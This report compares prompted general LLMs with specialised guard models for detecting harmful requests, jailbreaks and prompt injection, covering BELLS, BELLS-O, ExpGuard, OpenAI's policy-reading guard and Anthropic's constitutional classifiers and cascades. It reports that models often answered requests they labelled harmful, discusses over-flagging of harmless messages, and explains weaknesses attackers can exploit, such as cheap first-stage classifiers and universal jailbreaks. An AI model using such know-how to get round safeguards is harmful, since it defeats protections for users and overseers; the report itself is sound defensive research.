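| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 48% |
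| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |

LlamaGuard's 26-point loss of accuracy comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts, but the three models with the best public scores did get much worse. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B hardly changed, but this is weak evidence of better judgement because it caught only half of the harmful prompts in either set. It cleared only 12.5% of the harmful prompts as safe, so in most of its other failures it gave no verdict that Young's program could read.

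Young suggests that the public prompts contaminated the guard models' training data. This fits the large drops among the top scorers, but Young acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts were also less openly harmful than most of the public ones, so they may have been harder to catch. One could test the two explanations by writing new prompts as blunt as the public ones. If the guard models caught those, difficulty would be the better explanation.

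Disagreement about what counts as unsafe could also contribute. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), public benchmarks follow inconsistent safety policies, and Qwen3Guard's results match some benchmarks better when testers count its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. Young's new set included borderline cases, although two annotators rarely disagreed about the labels. The set had only 145 prompts, all written for the study, so the exact figures are uncertain by about eight points. Young tested no broad model, so the study can't show whether one would have done better. The independent BELLS tests do make that comparison.

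### Retraining, transfer and the limits of broad models

Defenders of narrow models have a good reply, which is that the developer can label some of the new inputs and train again. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, show how much this can help. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small LLM, on 35 English datasets, most of them about hate speech, and tested it on nine. They also trained nine more versions, each without the training data of one test dataset. These are the average scores on their 15 classification tasks, mostly macro-F1:

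| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuned without the dataset in question | 58.0 |
| Fine-tuned on all the datasets | 71.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 58.6 |

The narrow model beat GPT-5-mini by 12 points when it had trained on examples from the same dataset, and tied with it when it had not. About 30% of the improvement from fine-tuning carried over to datasets the model had not seen, and the rest required examples from the dataset itself. The prompts contained no definitions or annotation guidelines, which many datasets lacked, so the model probably learned from the extra examples, among other things, how each dataset's annotators used the labels.

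Fine-tuning on the other datasets made the model worse on five of the 15 tasks. Three of those five involved deciding whether an abusive text was aimed at a target. The share of targeted texts was 51% in one dataset and more than 85% in two others, so the annotators may have defined "targeted" differently. Training on English alone also lowered the model's classification scores in other languages.

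*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) reports that further training on a few examples from a new dataset improved a classifier's performance on that dataset but damaged its performance on the original task. Training on old and new data together did far less damage. Retraining requires somebody to notice that the inputs have changed and to label enough of the new ones.

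Some narrow training transfers well without new labels. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes only on synthetic conversations, and the probes still had an average AUROC above 0.91 on several real datasets. In *SafeVision* (2025), an image guard trained on varied questions and answers did about as well as GPT-4o on eight categories absent from its training data, such as gambling and guns. Two older image guards did much worse. All the models received the new rules and four examples in text, so the older guards did worse partly because they failed to follow instructions.

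Broad models can also perform worse when inputs change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares LLMs trained on earlier user prompts with LLMs trained on prompts from the test period. The longer the time between training and testing, the more often the earlier models gave the worse answer. The study measured the quality of written answers, not classification, but an LLM used as a classifier also has a training cutoff.

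### Hold out a source, a period or a category

A developer can check for these problems before putting a classifier into use by testing it on an entire group of related examples kept out of training, rather than on randomly chosen rows.

If the labelled messages come from several sources, the simplest choice is to train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for every source. The developer should set the threshold without using the held-out source, because a new source in real use won't come with labels. It also helps to report each source separately, because an average can hide a source on which the classifier fails. For a source with only harmless messages, the relevant figure is the false positive rate.

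The held-out data should come from the most recent period, to imitate the passage of time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that language models do best on text from years close to their training data, and that their performance drops more on later years than on earlier ones. Testing a new classifier on old data would therefore overestimate how well it will do on future data.

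The size of the loss varies greatly with the task. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained image networks to tell male from female students in American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The most accurate networks were right about 93% of the time on portraits from their training period but only 79% on later ones, as hairstyles and clothes changed. Pretrained encoders with a linear layer on top were less accurate on the training period but lost only 8 to 10 points. When the task was to sort scientific papers into seven subjects, most models lost only about 3 points of AUROC over time.

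Sometimes only one category changes. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text trained on data from 2010. Its scores for AI-written text stayed stable, but it became steadily worse at recognising human writing from later years, up to 2020. A developer who tracked only the detection rate would have missed the decline.

Holding out a category from training shows how a model handles a kind of harm that nobody has labelled. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) applies this test to a small guard model with four risk topics. The model did about as well as with full training on three of them, but its accuracy fell to 62.2% on copyright violations.

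The company with the chatbot could train on messages up to June and test on those from July to September, then repeat this with one customer or one type of crime left out. It should run the prompted LLM on the same messages, which should be recent and private to avoid contamination. Fomin adds that such a test measures ordinary change, not resistance to people who study a classifier to get past it.

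## Independent tests of AI safeguards

A company can use a guard model to check what users write, what its chatbot answers, or both. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an article from a firm that compares AI models, explains that the two checks catch different failures. Checking the request can stop a harmful message before the chatbot uses any computation on it. Checking the answer can catch a harmful response to an innocent-looking request, but the company may have to hold the answer back until the guard model has checked it.

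Guard models do three main jobs. Content moderation means recognising harmful requests or answers written in plain language. Jailbreak detection means recognising requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Prompt-injection detection means finding instructions that someone has planted in material an AI system reads, hoping the system will obey them. A planted instruction need not be dangerous in itself and might only tell the system to praise a product.

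### General models against products on the market

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a research centre in Paris, has published two tests of guard models that seem to contradict each other. For the first, called BELLS, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared six prompted LLMs with five safeguard products. Each LLM got a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, with no definition of either word. The test had 330 plain harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of harm, along with 330 harmless ones and about 4,200 disguised harmful ones. It combined the results into one score:

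BELLS score = ¼ × (plain requests detected) + ¼ × (disguised requests detected) + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

A program that never flags anything scores 0.5, and so does one that flags everything.

| System | Type | Plain requests detected | Disguised requests detected | False positive rate | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | General | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
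| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Product | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Product | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Product | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | Product | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | Product | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The headings of the two detection columns appear to be swapped in the original table, because LLM Guard catches almost no plain requests in the paper's breakdown by kind of harm. The score weights both columns equally, so the ranking is unaffected.

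All six general models scored higher than all five products, although the margins of error are too wide to show that Mistral Large is better than NeMo or Lakera Guard. Mariaccia and colleagues call this result the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection, a phrase AI researchers use for the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

The result is weaker evidence about broad and narrow models than it looks, because NeMo, the best product, was also a prompted broad model. NeMo is Nvidia's software for turning an LLM into a safeguard, and in this test it sent each request to GPT-3.5 with a long, elaborate prompt. GPT-4, a newer LLM, was given a one-line prompt. It detected about as many plain requests as NeMo and won mainly because it raised far fewer false alarms.

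LLM Guard and Prompt Guard had a different disadvantage, because their developers built them to spot attacks. They caught 80% and 55% of the disguised requests, respectively, but almost none of the plain ones. Their results can't show whether training on plain harmful requests beats prompting, because neither detector had such training. Mariaccia and colleagues defend testing them on both kinds of request because a real filter has to deal with every kind of misuse, which is fair for a buyer who wants one filter for everything.

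The fairest comparison in BELLS is between the general models and Llama Guard 4, Meta's content-moderation model, which was tested only on plain requests. Averaged over the 11 kinds of harm, Llama Guard 4 caught about 63% of them, while the general models caught 75% to 86%. Mariaccia and colleagues give no false positive rate for it, so some of the gap may come from a cautious threshold for flagging requests. Llama Guard 4 beat all the general models on expert advice, such as medical or legal advice, where it caught 47% and they caught 3% to 30%. Whether a chatbot may give such advice depends on company policy, and the word "harmful" in a prompt gives little indication of that policy.

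GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage because it produced the first draft of the labels, which two people then reviewed. This can't explain the high scores of Grok 2 and Claude.

The tests also showed why a separate check can help even when the chatbot is a capable LLM. Models often answered a request even though they labelled it harmful when asked to classify it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to 30% of cases, and Mistral Large did so in more than half.

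### Each system on its own job

The second test, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), first appeared in June 2026 and has since been revised. It compared 33 systems from 17 developers, this time running each specialised system only on the job it was built for. All the general models received the same prompt, which asked about harm. The table shows some of the leading systems.

| Job | System | Type | Detected | False positive rate |
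|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Harmful requests | Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| Harmful answers | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Harmful answers | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Disguised requests | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
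| Disguised requests | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Disguised requests | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

On content moderation, the best specialised systems and the best general-purpose LLMs did not differ significantly in detection. The median specialised system was about five times faster than the median LLM, partly because the researchers ran many of the specialised systems on their own hardware but reached most LLMs over the internet. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialised ones were still about three times faster. They were not always cheaper. A thousand requests sent one at a time cost $0.129 with Qwen3Guard and $0.064 with gpt-oss-120b, but Qwen3Guard's cost fell to $0.004 when it processed them in batches.

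The false positive rate of 0.0% in the test of harmful requests was measured on only 300 harmless ones, so the true rate could be higher. A system with a true rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. If a guard model caught 95% of those unsafe posts, about 4% of its flags would be wrong at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and more than a quarter at a rate of 1%. A test with 300 harmless requests is too small to distinguish between these two rates. Real traffic also contains borderline messages, which Waibl and colleagues left out.

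Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the 1,100 harmful requests in BELLS-O but only about 30% of the newly written harmful prompts in Young's test. Unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the gap, because people wrote about 300 of the BELLS-O requests by hand. Even if all of Qwen3Guard's roughly 56 misses were among those 300, it caught 81% of them. A more likely explanation is that Young's prompts were less openly harmful. Waibl and colleagues also counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as harmful, which raises detection.

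General models did better than specialised detectors on disguised requests. Their median detection rate was higher on three of the four datasets, and they wrongly flagged a median of 14.2% of harmless requests disguised in the same ways, compared with 50.4% for the specialised detectors. Waibl and colleagues suggest that general models respond to the content of a request, while many specialised ones respond to its form.

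*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for this. It found that some guard models caught more of the harmful requests about finance, medicine and law after the requests had been disguised. Disguising a request doesn't make it more harmful, so those models were probably reacting to the disguise itself.

Size may matter as well as breadth. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, one of the jailbreak detectors, has 86 million parameters, far fewer than any of the LLMs. BELLS-O did not include a large LLM fine-tuned specifically to detect jailbreaks, so its results can't separate the effect of narrow training from that of small size. Broad training doesn't fully solve the problem either. When requests used one kind of disguise, 17 of 19 systems caught less than half of them.

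Two dedicated detectors performed best on prompt injection, and no general model detected more than 69.2% of the injections. The general models were at a disadvantage because they were told to judge whether a text was harmful, and a planted instruction may be harmless. In Fomin's test, rewording an LLM's prompt made it detect far more planted instructions but also raise more false alarms.

### How far the two results fit together

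Most of the contradiction between BELLS and BELLS-O disappears when each system is tested on the task it was designed for. BELLS gave attack detectors low scores for missing plain harmful requests, while BELLS-O compared general models with purpose-built content moderators. BELLS-O also included strong guard models, such as Qwen3Guard, that BELLS did not.

The tie on content moderation holds for the best guard models but not for guard models in general. Llama Guard 4 trailed the general models in BELLS, even on the task it was built for, and it isn't among the leaders in BELLS-O. A company that picks a well-known guard model without testing it could do much worse than one that prompts an LLM. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different systems, so comparing them doesn't measure how much guard models improved between early 2025 and 2026.

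The two studies report different false positive rates because they tested different kinds of harmless messages. BELLS measured false positives only on ordinary harmless messages, of which Prompt Guard flagged 0.6% and LLM Guard none. For jailbreak detection, BELLS-O measured them on disguised harmless requests, and every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than 25% of these on average. One of the four datasets behind that average contains hundreds of disguised versions of a single harmless sentence, so a quarter of the average depends on how a system treats that sentence.

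Flagging a disguised but harmless request may not be a mistake. Ordinary users of a customer-service chatbot have little reason to disguise a question, so a detector that flags every disguise might flag few legitimate messages. If the chatbot reliably refuses plain harmful requests, a detector that catches only disguised ones could be a useful addition. However, it would catch only the disguises it recognises, and it suits a service for programmers or novelists less well because their ordinary messages may look unusual.

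BELLS-O therefore supports a weaker version of the bitter lesson. Waibl and colleagues, who include the lead researcher of BELLS, write that their results "refine rather than confirm" it. General ability seems to help most when the form of a request is misleading. It matters less on plain requests, where Ministral 3B, a small general model, detected about as much harm as the leading systems. The best content moderators still rely heavily on broad pretraining, since models like Qwen3Guard are LLMs further trained on safety labels.

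Newer or larger general models were not consistently better at catching disguised requests. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models and found that the newer or larger one produced fewer false positives in five. In three of those five, it also caught fewer attacks. GPT-5.4, for example, caught 86.4%, compared with 90.5% for GPT-5.2. In such cases, the newer or larger model may simply need more evidence before it flags something, which has the same effect as a higher threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a clearer improvement on Sonnet 4.5 because it caught slightly more attacks and reduced the false positive rate from 25.6% to 14.4%.

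Some detections credited to general models may have come from guard models. Waibl and colleagues counted a request as detected when the company running the LLM blocked it, but the block could have come from a separate safeguard around the LLM. Neither study could test the classifiers that companies such as Anthropic run only around their own models.

### Finance, medicine and law

Narrow training could give a classifier an advantage on requests that involve specialised knowledge. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help to hide risk. A guard model that recognises only the everyday meaning of "haircut" would not flag the request.

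ExpGuard is a guard model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless requests about them, and fine-tuned the model on these requests combined with more general safety data. The table gives F1 scores on the developers' own test set of 2,275 examples.

| Guard model | Requests (F1, %) | Answers (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
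| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| ExpGuard without the specialised training data | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis-Guard (stricter version) | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The specialised examples account for nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on requests. They added less than a point on answers, perhaps because an answer states the harm that a request only implies. Choi and colleagues emphasise ExpGuard's lead of 15.3 points over WildGuard on answers, but its lead over Aegis-Guard was only 5.5 points. The specialised data did not reduce performance elsewhere, as ExpGuard averaged 85.7% on six public datasets of requests and WildGuard averaged 84.2%.

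The main comparison included no prompted general model, so it can't show that ExpGuard beats one. The labelling process suggests how well such models might do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each reasoned in writing about every example, and Choi and colleagues kept an example only if at least two of the three chose the same category. Team members with banking experience then checked the financial part. Their labels for requests agreed with the models' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If about half of the requests were harmful, they agreed with the models on roughly 94% or 95% of all requests.

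A vote among prompted LLMs was therefore probably about as good as ExpGuard, which had an F1 of 94.1% on financial requests. The experts started from the models' labels and may have deferred to them, and no medical or legal experts checked the other two parts. The study is better evidence that a small model can learn a specialised task from several large models' labels and do it at much lower cost.

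Narrow models can also learn about new attacks from few examples. A version of ExpGuard trained with 270 additional disguised requests from these three fields beat every other guard model in the study on disguised requests. The team wrote those examples using one of the four attack methods in the test, so part of the test resembled the training data.

### Guard models and LLMs on the same texts

Hu's study offers a closer match between the two kinds of model, since they all classified the same texts. The guard models raised fewer false alarms on average, but one general model, Llama-3.1-8B, exaggerates the difference. On the six datasets used for this comparison, the general models flagged an average of 33% of harmless texts, or 23% without Llama. Individual models give a clearer picture:

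| Model | Type | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 28% | 8% | 18% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 19% | 17% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 40% | 11% | 25% |
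| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 4% | 50% | 27% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 11% | 50% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 82% | 9% | 46% |

The best guard model did about as well as a general model with more than four times as many parameters. The test used about 1,200 texts, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The training data for WildGuard and Aegis each overlapped with one of the six datasets, which probably raised their scores slightly. ShieldGemma's many misses are partly due to its policy, which covers only four types of harm. Hu used small open LLMs from 2023 and 2024 for the general group, so the table is weak evidence of how the guard models would compare with the best LLMs of late 2026.

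Artificial Analysis came close to isolating the effect of specialised training. It tested guard models and moderation services on 7,232 requests from three public datasets, and included two general models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, as an exploratory baseline. It also tested gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's guard versions of the same two models. However, the guard versions got a full policy with definitions, a list of harms and six examples, while the general versions got a short instruction to label each request safe or unsafe, without defining either word. Any difference in their results could therefore come from the policy or the training.

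Artificial Analysis ran this test in partnership with Nvidia, which makes several of the guard models tested, including the Nemotron Content Safety series. The firm says it carried out the analysis independently. It also published all the prompts, so others can repeat the test using the same policy for every model that accepts one.

### Synthetic prompts and disputed labels

Harmful test material is hard to collect and risky to share, so researchers often have an LLM write it. This can favour related models. In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B detected about 97% of harmful requests and led by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues suspected a bias because another model from the same company, Mistral, had written 380 of the 1,100 requests. They had an unrelated model paraphrase those 380, and Ministral's detection rate fell to 94% while the other systems' scores barely moved. The three-point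 drop means that Ministral missed about 33 more requests, or 9% of those paraphrased. It had apparently detected a statistical trace of the related model's writing, which researchers call a fingerprint.

The paraphrasing seems to have worked on requests, where synthetic examples are now no easier for Mistral's models than for others. Its effect on harmful answers is harder to check, because that dataset has no human-written examples to compare with the synthetic ones. Ministral still comes first on that dataset, so its lead deserves some caution. The researchers also reviewed only 200 of the 1,000 harmful request-answer pairs by hand.

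Using an LLM to select examples can bias a test even if it leaves no visible trace. For BELLS-O, Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered the synthetic requests before people approved them. For ExpGuard, Choi and colleagues discarded examples if the LLMs' verdict contradicted the purpose for which GPT-4o had written them. Both steps remove bad examples, but they can also remove harmful requests that LLMs fail to recognise. If so, the test overstates how well LLMs and guard models trained on LLMs' labels perform.

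Some labels are open to dispute however carefully people check them. ExpGuard labels as harmful a question about arbitrage betting, which means placing bets with several bookmakers to profit whatever the result. According to the label's own explanation, this isn't always illegal. In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise benchmarks for using improvised lists of risks instead of established safety policies. People disagree even when they apply an established policy. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two of the researchers labelled posts by Bluesky's own categories and reached a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

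Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 texts from six datasets without seeing the original labels. Both models' agreement with the original labels was high overall but much lower on the Aegis dataset. Of the 25 Aegis texts, one model disagreed with the original label on about four and the other on about five, while the models disagreed with each other on about one. The disputed labels may be wrong, or the two models may share a view of harm that the original labels did not reflect.

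Moderation systems also differ in strictness. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems for detecting hate speech, including dedicated moderation services and general LLMs, and found that the verdict on a text depended heavily on which system judged it. According to *FlexGuard* (2026), moderation systems that do well at one level of strictness can do much worse at another. A ranking from a public benchmark may therefore not hold for a company whose rules are stricter or looser than the benchmark's.

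## How AI companies combine broad and narrow safeguards

Most of what outsiders know about the classifiers AI companies use to safeguard their own models comes from the companies themselves. BELLS-O could not test these systems, and the companies keep many details private for security or commercial reasons. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published some figures, and all three describe systems that use broad and narrow models for different tasks.

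### A guard model that reads the policy

Like CoPE, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever written policy it is given, but it reasons in writing before giving a verdict. OpenAI made it in two sizes by further training its general gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares it with those models, with the larger general model gpt-5-thinking, and with Safety Reasoner, the internal tool it is modelled on.

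| Model | All policies correct (internal test) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores on the internal test are low because each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. OpenAI does not say how many policies there were. If there were five, and errors on them were independent, a model that was right about each policy 86% of the time would be right about all five only 47% of the time (0.86⁵).

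This scoring also enlarges the differences between models. With five policies, the scores of 46.3% and 32.5% would correspond to about 86% and 80% per policy, so the larger guard model's lead over its untuned version would shrink from 14 points to about six. On the two public datasets, its lead was only 2.5 and 2.6 points.

On ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to an open-source chatbot, gpt-5-thinking scored 81.0% and the larger guard model 79.3%. OpenAI used a short handwritten prompt for this dataset and its own safety policies for the 2022 dataset. Training a model to apply detailed policies may help less when the policy is short, but the 1.7-point difference is small enough that it could have another cause. OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, so anyone can repeat its public tests, but only OpenAI can repeat the internal test, where the guard models did best.

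OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples "can still perform better at classifying content" than gpt-oss-safeguard does when working from a policy. It recommends considering such a classifier for more complex risks. OpenAI publishes no figures for this comparison, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage is or where it begins.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends the policy-reading approach when a harm is new or changing, when labelled examples are scarce, or when a small classifier would struggle with the subject. Developers can then change the rules without collecting new labels. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts, and uses it to update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often releases new models with strict policies and adjusts them as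 it learns more about the risks.

This reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute in some launches. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore first runs small, fast classifiers that pick out messages on these subjects, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. The small classifiers need a high detection rate, but many false positives are acceptable because a harmless biology question they pick out is sent to Safety Reasoner rather than refused outright.

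### Training a narrow model on a broad model's examples

Anthropic uses broad models to write the training data for narrow ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking.

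An LLM that Anthropic has not trained to refuse harmful requests then writes questions and answers about every subject on the lists. A prompted model removes any accidental refusals. Other steps translate, paraphrase or disguise the examples, so that the classifier sees similar content in many forms. Finally, the researchers fine-tune a language model on the results and a pool of ordinary harmless texts. Because the labels come from the rules, nobody has to label thousands of dangerous messages by hand, and when the rules change, the researchers can generate new synthetic data instead of annotating again.

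The system has one classifier for requests and one for answers. The answer classifier gives a new score after every token the chatbot writes, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku with prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. They tried Sonnet with a plain instruction, with written reasoning, and with 32 labelled examples. The Haiku classifiers stopped more attacks than any of the prompted versions, added fewer refusals and cost less. A chatbot guarded by the Haiku classifiers refused more than 95% of test attacks that asked about chemical weapons, compared with 14% without classifiers. The test attacks used disguises that were not in the classifiers' training data.

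The small specialist clearly outperformed the larger generalist, but the two did not have the same information. Sonnet's prompt used a plain instruction about information useful for "causing widespread harm via chemical weapons", without the constitution's detailed lists. The Haiku classifiers had learned from many examples of each item on those lists. Adding examples to Sonnet's prompt generally helped, but it still did not match the smaller classifiers.

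The permitted subjects mattered as much as the forbidden ones. Adding training examples based on permitted subjects improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training set already contained other harmless texts. Examples close to the boundary between permitted and forbidden subjects probably help a classifier locate that boundary better than random harmless messages do.

The researchers also found that Haiku made a better classifier when they started from the version that had only been through pretraining than from the version already trained as a helpful and harmless assistant. They suggest that assistant training teaches the model an idea of harm that conflicts with the constitution. For example, the model may treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, while this constitution covers only chemical weapons. If they are right, this is negative transfer from the assistant training,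 not from the much broader pretraining.

A small narrow model may still lack the knowledge to judge difficult material. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test. When Sharma and colleagues held robustness fixed, larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. The classifier learned which subjects were forbidden from specialised data, but it also needed enough general ability to recognise those subjects.

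### Which version produced which figure

The paper's best-known results come from different systems. In the main red-teaming test, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a chatbot to answer nearly all harmful questions in a field. It offered up to $15,000 for a successful method, and about 183 of those invited actively took part. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

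That system, a research prototype with classifiers based on Sonnet, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for any company to offer it to the public. The later Haiku classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and compute by an estimated 23.7%, but they were tested against automated attacks, not the 3,000 hours of red-teaming used on the prototype. The refusal test used 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to only 19 more refusals, and the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

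Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bug bounty programme in which somebody found one universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper reports none, so the two documents probably describe different rounds of testing. The claim that there is no universal jailbreak can therefore be true of one version in one test but not of the approach in general.

### How two-stage systems save compute

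A two-stage system, or cascade, runs a cheap classifier on every message and an expensive one only on messages that the first finds suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues, in their study of re-used activations, calculate the average cost per message as

cost = *c₁* + *f* × *c₂*

where *c₁* is the cost of the first stage, *c₂* is the cost of the second, and *f* is the share of harmless messages that the first stage passes on. Harmful messages are so rare that *f* is practically the share of all traffic.

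Suppose the first stage uses 1% of the main model's compute and the second uses 100%, because it is a prompted LLM as large as the chatbot. If the first stage passes on 5% of messages, the total is 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 6%, compared with 100% for running the second stage on everything. In this example, the fraction of messages passed on, *f*, affects the total more than the first stage's compute does. Halving the first stage's compute would reduce the total only to 5.5%, while passing on 20% of messages would raise it to 21%.

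A cascade can also reduce false alarms. In the example of the company whose chatbot receives a million messages, 100 of which ask for help with a serious crime, the first stage catches 98 of those requests. It also passes on 5% of the harmless messages, or about 50,000. The second stage then catches 90% of the 98, or 88, and wrongly flags 1% of the 50,000, or 500. The whole system therefore detects 88% of the harmful requests with a false positive rate of 0.05%, and about 15% of its flags are correct. With the same error rates, the second stage alone would catch 90 requests but raise about 10,000 false alarms.

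The reduction in false alarms depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. They will often flag the same harmless messages, so the second stage would probably wrongly flag more than 1% of the harmless messages that reach it. But Cunningham and colleagues found that some cascades did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone. They think the first stage removed many harmless messages that the second would have flagged, and few harmful ones. Using a probe or a single retrained layer as the first stage reduced the computation needed more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

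The main weakness is that requests the first stage misses never reach the second. In the example, the first stage misses two criminal requests, so even a perfect second stage could not raise the detection rate above 98%. Lowering the first stage's threshold would catch more such requests, but it would raise *f* and therefore the cost.

Missed requests are also hard to notice. If the company checked 10,000 random messages from the roughly 950,000 that the first stage cleared, it would have only about a 2% chance of finding either of the two. Attackers make this worse because they only need to find messages that the first classifier, which uses less compute and is usually weaker, labels harmless. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a cascade that does well on a fixed set of test prompts may therefore not do as well against people who look for this weakness.

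### Anthropic's second generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built Anthropic's newer system in three steps. First, they replaced the separate checks of requests and answers with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless out of context. This increased the computation required by half. Second, they put a smaller classifier in front of that one. Third, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe on the chatbot's activations.

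In the table, a high-risk attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The compute figures are relative to a rebuilt version of the older system.

| System | Compute | High-risk attacks found | Red-teaming attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
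| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The two-stage design accounts for only part of the reduction in compute. The first two-stage system reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, but a newer second-stage classifier and engineering improvements alone would have reduced it by a factor of 3. That system's first stage used about a third as much compute per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The first stage therefore accounted for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total compute, so making it more efficient was the obvious way to save more.

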